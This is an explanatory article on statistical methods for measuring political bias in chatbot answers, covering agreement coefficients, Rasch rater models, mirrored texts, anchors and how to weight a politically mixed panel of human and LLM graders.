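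Many uses of bias ratings involve such a threshold. For example, a government agency might refuse to buy a chatbot if more than 5% of its answers score 3 or higher for severity. The lenient rater in the example would give one answer in three a score that high, and the strict rater would give two in three. Absolute agreement also matters when someone compares this year's scores with a different grader's scores from last year.

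Calculating a second ICC that leaves out the variance between raters can reveal a difference in strictness. This consistency ICC is 1 in the example, compared with 0.67 for absolute agreement. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019) explain in *Intraclass correlation* that a consistency ICC larger than the absolute-agreement ICC indicates systematic differences between raters.

Neither ICC isolates political tilt. If a rater is a point too harsh on right-wing answers and a point too lenient on left-wing ones, their average may be normal, and the tilt then becomes part of the error variance, along with random mistakes. Separating tilt from random mistakes requires a model with terms for each rater's strictness and tilt. Tilt can also change a ranking, because it raises some chatbots' scores and lowers others'.

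### Repeatable verdicts can be wrong

The best recent evidence on repeatability comes from general grading. None of the 2026 studies below tested graders on political answers, so their percentages may not apply to political grading, but the same kinds of error probably occur there.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict on that pair. The order of the two answers varied at random, so some of these differences may have come from a preference for whichever answer came first.

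That figure understates how often two single runs would disagree. If a grader picks one answer 86% of the time and the other 14%, two runs will disagree in 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of cases.

The average also combines stable and unstable questions. On 14 of the 29 questions, 2.9% of verdicts flipped, compared with 23.6% on the other 15. The unstable questions were mostly about writing, coding and reasoning. Political essays seem closer to these than to the factual questions on which the graders were stable, though the study didn't test this.

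Setting the models' randomness to its minimum cut the flips to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning had a larger effect, changing the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. A grader can therefore look very reliable when the same prompt is rerun but give different verdicts under an equally good prompt.

The models also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. The ICC across repeated scores was 0.58 for GPT-4o mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1 mini. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so an 8 and a 9 from single runs are not clearly different. Repeating the grading helps. On average, the majority result from 11 runs matched the majority result from 50 runs 95% of the time. For the unstable questions, even 50 runs were not enough to reach that level.

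Repeating a grading run can't correct an error that the grader makes every time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as graders on chat answers, mathematics, coding and other general tasks. They measured repeatability as the alpha between repeated runs. They also showed the graders each pair of answers in both orders and measured position bias, which is how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%.

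| Grader | Repeatability | Position bias | Kappa with objectively correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.578 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.875 |

Qwen was the most repeatable grader in the study and one of the least accurate. In a political audit, position bias could be mistaken for political bias. If an evaluator always lists the left-wing answer first, and the grader picks the first answer 69% of the time regardless of content, the left-wing answers will win 69% of comparisons in every rerun. Grading each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this error.

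Norman and colleagues warn that raw agreement exaggerates graders' ability. On one set of chat answers, all 21 graders' agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. They attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, but at that rate 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, not the 0.48 they report. Their agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them, which probably explains much of the gap. Correcting for chance is still good advice, but these figures don't show how much difference it makes.

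The same researchers recommend a minimum set of checks before anyone uses a grader:

- report kappa or alpha beside raw agreement
- swap the order of the answers
- run the grader at least three times
- test it on at least two kinds of task
- check a highly repeatable grader for position bias before calling it reliable

Testing on several tasks matters because Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on chat answers but 20th on tasks with objectively correct answers. But a grader could pass all five checks and still favour one party, since none involves political content. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) similarly measures a grader's accuracy separately from its robustness to biases such as position bias. Anyone evaluating political answers would need to add mirrored left-wing and right-wing texts to either scheme.

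### The choice of rating scale

A rating scale's range affects both severity scores and agreement. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLMs rate 150 items on three scales. The items included toxic statements and moral choices but no party politics. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between the average human score and the average LLM score was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.840 from 0 to 100, and 0.805 from 0 to 10.

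*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that LLM judges' scores matched people's ratings of sentiment and toxicity slightly better on scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100 than on coarser ones. This may be compatible with Li and colleagues' result. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so their 0–5 scale could be as precise as their 0–100 one, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff used whole numbers on their coarser scales. Neither study shows that one scale is best for political bias.

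The second study used ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and most of them came close to the human averages. But changing the scale alone could shift a grader's average error by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point range. Graders overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average when the scale ran from −3 to +3. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the graders treated zero as "neutral", when it was meant as the midpoint between mild and severe. A scale from −3 to +3 suits slant better, because zero does mean neutral there. For severity, which has no negative values, a scale that starts at zero avoids the problem.

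The models also marked answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong. Their accuracy averaged 96.5%, but graders with similar accuracy made different kinds of error, with some mostly accepting wrong answers and others mostly rejecting right ones. Two graders of political bias could likewise both be 95% accurate, with one missing real bias and the other reporting bias that wasn't there. The 96.5% may also be too high. For 553 of the 600 questions, the correct verdict was defined as the one given by at least 90% of the grader set-ups, so an error that nearly all of them shared would count as correct.

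### Typos that look like bias

Reruns use the same text, so they can't show how a grader reacts to harmless differences in spelling. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, using 3,822 answers about social stereotypes. In one example, two employees are working a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. Four AI models judged whether each answer pointed to one person, the other or neither. The researchers then added typos to about 30% of the words and had the models judge the answers again.

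| Grader | Neutral verdict became biased | Biased verdict became neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Here "biased" means only that the grader picked one of the two people. Llama changed about 11% of its neutral verdicts to biased, and almost none of its biased verdicts to neutral. Random errors should have gone in both directions. GPT-5.4's changes were close to balanced, so the problem seems to be much smaller in stronger models.

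The researchers designed the typos to leave the meaning unchanged but didn't have people check this. If one side's posts contained more typos, a weak grader could find more bias on that side. This risk is greater for evaluators who grade social media posts than for those who grade chatbots, which make few spelling mistakes. An overall rate of changed verdicts would not reveal this problem, so evaluators should also report the direction of the changes.

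### How one coefficient can hide a partisan split

Combining different kinds of text can make agreement look better than it is. In the study by Li and colleagues, the six LLMs had an ICC of 0.944 on the 0–5 scale across all 150 items, but only 0.632 for chat answers and 0.573 for summaries. An ICC is high when texts differ much more than raters do, so adding obviously toxic and obviously harmless items raises it. In a political audit, adding a few manifestos from the far left and far right would also raise the ICC, even if the graders disagreed on every ordinary chatbot answer.

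Combining raters' judgments can hide a split between parties. Suppose four Democrats and one Republican each mark 100 chatbot answers as biased or acceptable.

| Answers | Number | Each Democrat | The Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60 | acceptable | acceptable |
| Severely slanted, half to each side | 20 | biased | biased |
| Mildly slanted to the left | 10 | acceptable | biased |
| Mildly slanted to the right | 10 | biased | acceptable |

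Alpha for all five raters is 0.81, just above the common threshold of 0.8. But kappa between the Republican and any of the four Democrats is only 0.52, and they disagree about every mildly slanted answer. Alpha is high because six of the ten pairs of raters are two Democrats, who always agree. It would fall to about 0.68 with two Democrats and two Republicans, even if each rated the answers as their party does here.

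Comparing the raters' overall strictness would not reveal the split either, since each rater marks exactly 30 answers as biased. Counting left-slanted and right-slanted answers separately does reveal it. The Democrats mark 10 of the 20 left-slanted answers and all 20 of the right-slanted ones as biased, and the Republican does the reverse.

The panel's majority label is always the Democrats' label. An LLM grader that reproduced it perfectly would have a kappa of 1 with the panel and would share the Democrats' tilt. Li and colleagues compared their LLMs with men and women separately, which could reveal a similar problem for gender, but not with separate political groups.

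### What a report of bias severity should state

A published severity score should come with enough detail for a reader to see whether the result depends on who graded the answers, or how. At a minimum, this means:

- agreement within each political group of raters and between the groups, in place of one pooled coefficient
- each group's average severity scores for left-slanted and right-slanted answers, with the slant determined separately from the severity ratings
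- how often verdicts change when the grader runs again, and in which direction
- the same figures for at least one reworded rubric and, if the grader compares two answers, for the reverse order
- the full distribution of scores, so that readers can see how rare bias was
- a confidence interval for every coefficient and for the gap between the two sides

Evaluators should report an LLM grader's agreement with Democratic and Republican raters separately, because the grader doesn't belong to a political group itself. If it agrees much more with one party's raters than with the other's, its average agreement with people is a poor measure of its fairness.

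Agreement coefficients need confidence intervals because they are less precise than two decimal places suggest. Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.55 without one. If its 250 prompts for each model produced 250 pairs of answers, or 1,500 across the six models, a rough 95% interval would be 0.47 to 0.63 for all six models together and 0.36 to 0.74 for a single model. Both calculations treat the pairs as independent, but all six models answered the same prompts, so the interval for the 1,500 pairs should probably be wider. An evaluator can allow for this by resampling whole topics instead of single pairs, and by resampling the raters too if the result is meant to apply to people outside the panel.

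## Estimating each rater's strictness and political tilt

Agreement coefficients describe a panel of raters as a whole. To find out how strict each rater is and how far each one tilts left or right, an evaluator needs a statistical model that estimates the two separately. Educational testing has used such models for decades because a student's essay mark can depend on which examiner reads it.

### The many-facet Rasch model

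The many-facet Rasch model treats every rating as the combined result of several causes, or facets. Suppose raters answer several questions about a text, such as how loaded its wording is and how much of the other side's case it leaves out, each on a scale from 0 to 3. For any two neighbouring scores, the model gives the log-odds that a rater will choose the higher one:

log-odds = text's severity − question's difficulty − rater's leniency − category threshold

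A question is difficult if few texts get high scores on it. The threshold is the extra difficulty of moving from one particular score to another, such as from 2 to 3. Leniency is the opposite of strictness. All four quantities share one scale, so a leniency of 1 cancels a severity of 1.

To allow for political tilt, the evaluator subtracts one more term, which is the rater's extra leniency when the text attacks a particular side.

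The simplest case is a single yes-or-no question, "Is this text biased?", with difficulty and threshold both set to zero. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−x). The table shows how likely each of two raters is to flag a text with a severity of 0.5.

| Rater | Log-odds | Probability of flagging |
|---|---|---|
| A, with leniency −0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.73 |
| B, with leniency 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.50 |
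| B, if 0.8 more lenient when a text attacks the right | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 0.31 |

The difference between 0.73 and 0.50 is strictness, and the difference between 0.50 and 0.31 is political tilt.

The same tilt has less effect on extreme texts. At a severity of 3.5, B's probability of flagging would fall only from 0.95 to 0.90. A test made up of obvious propaganda could therefore miss a tilt that matters for ordinary chatbot answers.

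Software estimates each text's severity and each rater's leniency by finding the values that make the actual ratings most probable. This requires raters to overlap. When A and B rate the same text, its severity cancels out of the difference between their log-odds, leaving only the difference in leniency. A chain of shared texts has to connect the raters, but they don't all have to rate every text. If one rater scored only left-wing answers and another scored only right-wing ones, it would be impossible to tell from the ratings whether the second rater was lenient or the right-wing answers were milder.

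Papers on Rasch models usually call a rater who gives low scores "severe". The term fits when scores measure quality, as in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), where people and LLMs score summaries. On a scale of hatefulness or bias, however, a low score is lenient, so a "severe" rater is one who flags little.

### Nine LLMs on a human scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied the model to LLMs that rate hate speech. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people labelled 50,070 social media comments by answering ten questions about each, ranging from whether it was respectful to whether it called for genocide. The corpus was built for this kind of analysis, and *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) describes how its creators combined the ten answers into one continuous score while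 estimating each annotator's leniency, which they called the annotator's "perspective".

Nine LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same ten questions about 5,990 of the comments. Scores based only on the LLMs' answers put the comments in almost the same order as scores based only on people's answers, with a rank correlation of 0.916.

All nine LLMs were stricter than people, however, flagging hateful features more readily than the median human annotator. GPT-5.4 was closest to people, with a leniency of −0.18, and Llama was furthest, at −1.27. The gap of 1.09 means that Llama's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings were about three times GPT-5.4's, since e^1.09 is about 3. Across a wider set of 33 LLMs, more capable ones tended to be more lenient (a correlation of 0.52). If the same holds for political bias, an evaluator who replaces a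 grader with a more capable one could see bias scores fall even though the chatbots had not changed.

A single strictness score can hide differences between questions. The LLMs used the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall strictness would predict, but they were more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. For example, 65.2% of people found a comment that swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language dehumanising, compared with two of the nine LLMs (22.2%). A grader of political bias could likewise be strict in applying the overall label "biased" but lenient about each specific fault in the rubric.

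Sachdeva and Boudol then added a term for each combination of LLM and targeted group. Nine LLMs and 14 groups gave 126 terms, of which 82 were statistically significant.

| Group the comment targeted | LLMs compared with their own usual strictness |
|---|---|
| Muslims | All nine flagged more readily |
| Jewish people | Most flagged more readily |
| Gay people | Most flagged less readily |
| Black people | More capable LLMs generally flagged less readily, less capable ones more readily |

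Chance alone would produce about 13 significant terms at the 10% level, the loosest the paper marks, so the LLMs' strictness clearly depended on the target. But the count of 82 may be too high, because the tests seem to treat an LLM's ten answers about a comment as independent evidence, and an LLM that misreads a comment will probably get several answers wrong together.

None of these terms measures political tilt, because the group a comment targets doesn't determine the comment's political side. A hostile comment about Muslims could come from a right-wing nationalist or a left-wing critic of religion, and a left-wing user can insult a gay conservative. Measuring tilt would require the same analysis with "attacks the left" and "attacks the right" in place of the 14 groups.

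The method also works for human raters. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) fitted a separate Rasch model to the comments about each of eight social groups, which gave eight estimates of each annotator's tendency to detect hate speech, one per group. The researchers treated no label as the correct one, so the estimates can only be used to compare annotators with one another.

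### Adding a term for political direction

In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe a more flexible model for LLM graders ("autograders"). All their examples use simulated data, so the paper explains how to analyse a grader but gives no evidence about how biased real graders are.

Their model gives each answer a position on a hidden continuous scale, and cut-offs divide the scale into the scores that graders use. In the basic version, the position depends on who graded the answer and which LLM wrote it. Further terms can capture whether a grader favours a particular LLM or is unusually harsh on a particular question. The test for self-preference in *Clash of Languages* mixed a grader's strictness with its treatment of its own answers. Separate terms for the two would avoid this problem.

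An evaluator could add political direction in the same way:

position = overall average + grader's strictness + answer's difference from others on its side + direction × (average gap + grader's extra gap)

Direction is +½ for a right-leaning answer and −½ for a left-leaning one. The average gap is how much higher graders score right-leaning answers than left-leaning ones on average, and the extra gap is how far one grader's gap is above or below that average. If the average gap is 0.4 and a grader's extra gap is 0.3, that grader scores right-leaning answers 0.7 higher than left-leaning ones.

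The method is Bayesian, so it starts from a range of plausible values for each term and narrows that range as ratings come in. The result might be a 95% probability that a grader's extra gap lies between 0.1 and 0.5, which is more useful than a single estimate when there are few ratings.

Dubois and colleagues also let the model learn about each rater from others of the same type. They use people and autograders as the types, but an evaluator of political bias could use Democrats, Republicans and LLM graders. Suppose a Republican has rated only a few answers, which suggest a gap of 1.5 with a standard error of 1. Other Republicans' gaps average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model weights each figure by one divided by its variance:

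(1 × 1.5 + 4 × 0.5) / (1 + 4) = 0.7

This keeps a few odd ratings from making a rater look like an extremist. It also makes a real extremist look more moderate until they have rated more answers.

The fitted model can also show why raters disagree. In one simulated example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, but it rose substantially when Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's strictness from the model and recalculated alpha from the adjusted scores. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences in strictness. Removing each grader's political gap as well would show how much of the remaining disagreement was political.

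### Predicting reliability from a pilot study

Before paying for a large evaluation, an evaluator may want to know how many raters it needs and how often each should grade a text. Generalizability theory answers this with a small pilot study. Like the intraclass correlation, it separates the variance between texts from the variance between raters, but it also splits the error variance into two parts:

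- rater-by-text: disagreements about which texts are worse, including those caused by political tilt
- run: changes when the same rater grades the same text again

With n raters and r runs for each, the predicted reliability of the average score is:

reliability = text / (text + (rater + rater-by-text) / n + run / (n × r))

If only the ranking of the texts matters, the rater term drops out.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides real figures, though for student essays. Twelve LLMs each graded 977 Portuguese-language essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Differences between essays, including their topics, made up about 60% of the variance. Differences in strictness made up 17%, disagreement about particular essays or topics 15%, and differences between repeated runs 8%. With these shares, the formula gives the following predictions.

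| Design | Reliability of scores | Reliability of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| One LLM, one run | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One LLM, four runs | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Four LLMs, one run each | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Four runs of one LLM cost about as much as one run each of four LLMs but help far less. The last row is probably too optimistic, because the formula assumes raters make independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that ten LLM judges provided only as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

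*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports an even larger rater effect on an AI safety benchmark. The choice among three LLM judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and the judges' disagreement about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Wording may matter more in political grading, where the rubric has to define a much more disputed concept, so a pilot study should use several wordings as well as several graders.

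An evaluator comparing left and right should also separate each rater's political tilt from the rest of the rater-by-text variation, because tilt doesn't average out over a thousand answers the way other disagreements about individual texts do.

Estimates of strictness can also go out of date when a grader is updated. The twelve essay graders differed by up to 219 points in average strictness, though their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who compares this year's bias scores with last year's therefore has to estimate the grader's strictness again after every update. Regrading 20 of the same essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes Sunkavalli studied.

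### When every rater has the same tilt

The ratings alone can show how raters differ, but not an error they all share. Suppose every rater is 0.8 more lenient when a text attacks the right. Such a text with a severity of 0.5 will get the same ratings that untilted raters would give a text with a severity of −0.3. The Rasch model will estimate the text's severity as −0.3 and every rater's tilt as zero, and these estimates will fit the ratings as well as the true values would.

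The model can estimate only the differences between raters' tilts, so it needs a convention to fix their overall level. This table is based on the assumption that the model sets the average tilt to zero.

| Rater | True extra leniency towards attacks on the right | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | +0.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Rater B seems neutral and Rater C seems to tilt the other way, although all three are lenient towards attacks on the right. The average gap in a political version of Dubois and colleagues' model would have the same problem.

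A shared tilt can even make a panel look more reliable. Suppose the variances in the essay example, 0.60, 0.17, 0.15 and 0.08, came from severity ratings of chatbot answers. Half the answers lean left, half lean right, and the two halves are equally severe. If every rater adds one point to the right-leaning answers, the variance between texts rises from 0.60 to 0.85. The predicted reliability of four raters then rises from 0.86 to 0.89, because the formula treats the tilt as a real difference between the texts.

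Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, built a similar error into simulated grades for language learners' writing. Each additional standard deviation of length raised the simulated LLMs' scores by 0.23 points more than it raised human raters' scores, on a scale from 0 to 5. The LLMs' average scores still met the usual standards for agreement with people. The error appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between LLM and human scores with the length of the answers. An evaluator of political bias could compare that gap with the answers' political side instead.

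That check treats the human scores as correct, and so do the group terms in *Rating the Raters*. With people's scores as the standard, all nine LLMs flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their usual strictness predicted. The LLMs may share an oversensitivity to such comments, or the people may have been too tolerant of them, and the Rasch model gives no way to determine which.

### Mirrored texts

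Detecting a shared tilt requires information from outside the ratings, which mirrored texts provide by design. An evaluator could write "Republican leaders are lying to you about the budget" and then swap in "Democratic leaders". If the two versions are equally severe, the evaluator can set their severities equal in the Rasch model, and any consistent difference between the ratings of the two versions must come from the raters.

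Suppose B flags the version that attacks Democrats 50% of the time and the version that attacks Republicans 31% of the time. The log-odds are 0 and −0.8, so B's tilt is the difference, 0.8. This method works even if every other rater has the same tilt.

Psychologists used this approach on people long before LLM graders existed. In the classic test of partisan bias, people evaluate matched information that either suits or challenges their politics. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 51 such studies and concluded that liberals and conservatives were about equally biased. Baron and Jost objected in *False Equivalence* that the researchers who ran those studies had not chosen their issues and materials to compare the two sides. Ditto and colleagues (2019) defended their result but agreed that it did not settle whether the two sides are equally biased in general.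 Likewise, a grader's tilt on a test with mirrored insults may not match its tilt on tax policy.

Mirrored statements are hard to match exactly, and any mismatch adds error to the estimated tilt. If the attack on Democrats is 0.3 more severe than the attack on Republicans, B's true tilt is 0.5, not 0.8. Averaging over many pairs reduces the error from random mismatches, but not from mismatches that consistently make the attacks on one party more severe.

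Even the two sentences in the budget example would be unequal if only one party's leaders had lied, because one would be a fair criticism and the other a false accusation. Many political terms also have no exact opposite. "Pro-life" and "pro-choice" are each a favourable name that one side chose for itself, but "death tax", a hostile name for inheritance tax, has no obvious left-wing counterpart.

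*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots treat political subjects alike by pairing subjects with similar roles on opposite sides, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, socialism and capitalism, and Islam and Christianity. These pairs would be a weaker test of graders, because a rater could reasonably give different severity scores to the same criticism of each subject. Obama and Reagan had different records, and Christianity is the majority religion in the United States while Islam is a small minority one.

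The person who decides whether a pair is equal may also share the raters' tilt. It helps to check the pairs with people from both parties, but they may disagree. If they do, the evaluator can estimate the grader's tilt twice, once using Republicans' severity ratings as the standard and once using Democrats'. Suppose the grader is 0.9 more lenient towards attacks on the right by the Republicans' standard and 0.1 more lenient by the Democrats'. It is then more lenient towards such attacks than either party's raters. If it were instead 0.5 more lenient by the Republicans' standard and 0.3 stricter by the Democrats', it would fall between the parties, and the evaluator could not tell from the ratings which standard was neutral.

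### Outside anchors

An anchor is a text whose severity the evaluator fixes in advance from other evidence. Sunkavalli tested anchors on essays and found that adjusting each LLM's average to match the human scores on 100 essays cut the typical error on other essays from 191 to 160 points. Most of the remaining error came from disagreements about particular essays, which a single adjustment can't remove. Such an adjustment can't remove political tilt either, so the anchors have to include texts from both political sides, with a separate adjustment for each.

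Anchors fail if the people who scored them share the graders' tilt. Sunkavalli shows this formally in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (2026). The covariance between two graders' scores, which measures how far they rise and fall together, contains both true severity and any error that the graders share. The covariance between a grader's scores and the anchors' contains only true severity, as long as the anchors are free of that error. Subtracting one from the other leaves the shared error:

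variance of shared error = covariance between graders − covariance between graders and anchors

In the earlier example, the graders' shared tilt raised the variance between texts from 0.60 to 0.85. Graders would have a covariance of 0.85 with each other and 0.60 with untilted anchors, so the formula would correctly give 0.25 for the shared error. If the anchors had the same tilt, both covariances would be 0.85 and the formula would wrongly give zero.

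Sunkavalli also derives a method for estimating how far the anchors share the graders' error. The method requires at least two sets of anchors and can't detect an error that affects all the graders and anchors equally. It hasn't yet worked on real ratings, because both panels Sunkavalli tried failed a preliminary check of the method's assumptions.

Another kind of anchor has a known political direction but an unknown severity. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) trained versions of two language models to give liberal or conservative answers, and used them to calibrate a left–right scale for other models' answers. Researchers could use such answers to test whether a grader recognises the two sides, but not whether it treats them equally, because the conservative version may be more extreme than the liberal one.

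Planted flaws, like the missing arguments described earlier, can also serve as anchors. Factual errors, such as an invented statistic, depend less on anyone's politics, but they would have to be equally easy to spot on both sides, and they would test only accuracy. For loaded wording or a missing argument, someone still has to judge how severe the fault is.

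## Choosing and combining a panel of raters

A panel's political make-up affects its score even when every rater is careful. Suppose Democrats give a set of left-leaning answers an average severity of 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 3, and Republicans give the same answers 2.0. A panel of 70% Democrats and 30% Republicans averages 1.3, and an evenly split panel averages 1.5.

### Weighting the parties

The right way to average ratings across parties depends on the claim. If the claim is about how biased Americans find the answers, each group should count in proportion to its share of the population. If the claim is that a chatbot treats the two parties equally, equal weights are easier to defend. With population weights, the larger party would have more influence over what counts as neutral, and the standard would change whenever people switched parties. Neither average necessarily gives the correct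 severity, since one party may be right about how biased the answers are.

An evaluator who reports both groups' scores, such as 1.0 and 2.0, does not have to choose how to weight them, since readers can calculate any weighted average themselves. The evaluator needs a single number only to rank chatbots or apply a threshold, and should then set the weights before seeing the ratings.

Reweighting can correct for a politically unbalanced panel, but it makes the average rating less precise. If a panel has 70 Democrats and 30 Republicans and each party gets half the total weight, the average is about as precise as one from 84 evenly split raters. With 95 Democrats and five Republicans, the average is as precise as one from 19 evenly split raters, and it depends heavily on whether those five Republicans are typical.

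Independents need a group of their own, because they don't always fall halfway between the parties. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) analysed how 16,221 Americans rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Liberals and independents each had about 25% lower odds than conservatives of asking for the same comment to be removed.

That result also conflicts with the surveys on content removal, in which Democrats were the stricter party. The conservatives in this sample seem to have been stricter mostly because they found the comments more toxic. Once the analysis accounted for each person's toxicity rating, liberals and conservatives no longer differed significantly. An evaluator therefore can't rely on another study to determine which party is stricter, and has to measure it on the texts and raters at hand.

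Giving each party equal weight works badly in countries with many parties. If a right-wing party split in two, the right would gain weight although no voter had changed their mind. Sorting parties into a left and a right bloc avoids this, but some parties are left-wing on the economy and right-wing on immigration. In countries with many parties, it is probably better to report a score for each party's voters and weight any overall average by the number of voters.

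### Gaps in a representative panel

Chen and Lee mainly asked which groups a panel protects. They simulated teams of 20 moderators with different mixes of gender, race and sexual orientation. For each comment, one team member who had rated it decided whether to remove it. The researchers then calculated how much of the toxicity perceived by each group these decisions removed.

As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Matching the team to the US population did not protect every group equally. Across four realistic teams, including the one matched to the population, the reduction was only 10.6% to 13.5% for Black respondents and 9.3% to 11.4% for lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) respondents. LGB respondents did better than others only when they made up more than about 40% of the team.

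Part of this pattern may come from the design of the simulation. Each comment had only about five ratings, so a group's view of a comment often came from one or two people. If one of them was also the moderator, the simulation apparently compared that person's decision with their own toxicity rating. People tend to agree with themselves, so even two randomly chosen groups would each seem better protected when their own members moderated. Under a representative team, this effect would raise the apparent protection of small groups least, because few of the moderators would belong to them.

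The artefact can't explain all of the effect, because Hispanic respondents are also a small group and their reduction under the representative team was 26.6%. Rerunning the simulation with shuffled group labels would show how much of the effect is real. The study used politics only as a control variable, so it doesn't show whom a mostly liberal or mostly conservative team would protect.

### Majority votes and predicted juries

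Averaging the ratings gives the larger group more influence, and a majority vote can give it all of the influence, as in the earlier panel of four Democrats and one Republican. Xu and Jurgens point out that a majority can also outvote the few raters who know a subject well.

Simple ways of combining ratings can work well when the panel is balanced and the question is factual. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which small, politically balanced crowds rated the accuracy of headlines, and their ratings predicted whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true.

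Jury learning lets the evaluator choose whose ratings count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained a model to predict how each annotator in a toxicity dataset would rate a new comment. The model used the comment's text, patterns learned from that annotator's earlier ratings, and traits such as race, gender and politics. The evaluator sets the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example four liberals, four conservatives and four independents. The program draws 100 juries with that makeup, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

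The predictions for individual annotators were off by an average of 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for everyone. Sixteen content moderators then designed their own juries, which changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mainly on comments that annotators had disagreed about more than usual.

The method predicts how people would vote but doesn't determine who should get a vote. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. They suggest publishing the jury's composition so that other people can object to it.

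Predicted juries may also look less divided than real ones. Chen and Lee used a similar model to fill in missing removal decisions. It reproduced each group's overall removal rate, but on the most toxic comments it predicted gaps between groups only about half as large as those observed. Some of the observed gap may again come from people agreeing with themselves. In studies of political bias, the gap between parties is often what is being measured, so real ratings from both parties are safer.

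### How Community Notes finds agreement across viewpoints

On Community Notes, users of X write notes that correct misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, a method known as bridging. Wojcik and colleagues, who developed it at Twitter, predict each rating with this equation:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

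A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The first term, μ, is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's general helpfulness. The last two terms are the positions of the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints, with zero in the middle. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if on opposite sides. The software estimates all these values from the ratings alone, so raters don't have to state a party.

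Suppose μ is 0.2, every rater has average leniency (i_u = 0), and left-wing and right-wing raters sit at −1 and +1. All the left-wing raters call a note helpful and all the right-wing ones call it unhelpful. An i_n of 0.3 and an f_n of −0.5 fit these ratings exactly:

left-wing raters: 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 1

right-wing raters: 0.2 + 0.3 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0

The note fails because its i_n is below the required 0.40. It would fail even if 84 of its 100 raters were left-wing, but the system's original rule accepted any note that 84% of raters found helpful.

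The real procedure also penalises large values, five times as heavily for general helpfulness as for viewpoint. It therefore attributes support to shared politics where possible.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the method in a survey of Twitter users. People who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. People who saw notes chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely. Republicans rated the bridging notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Democrats about 3 points more.

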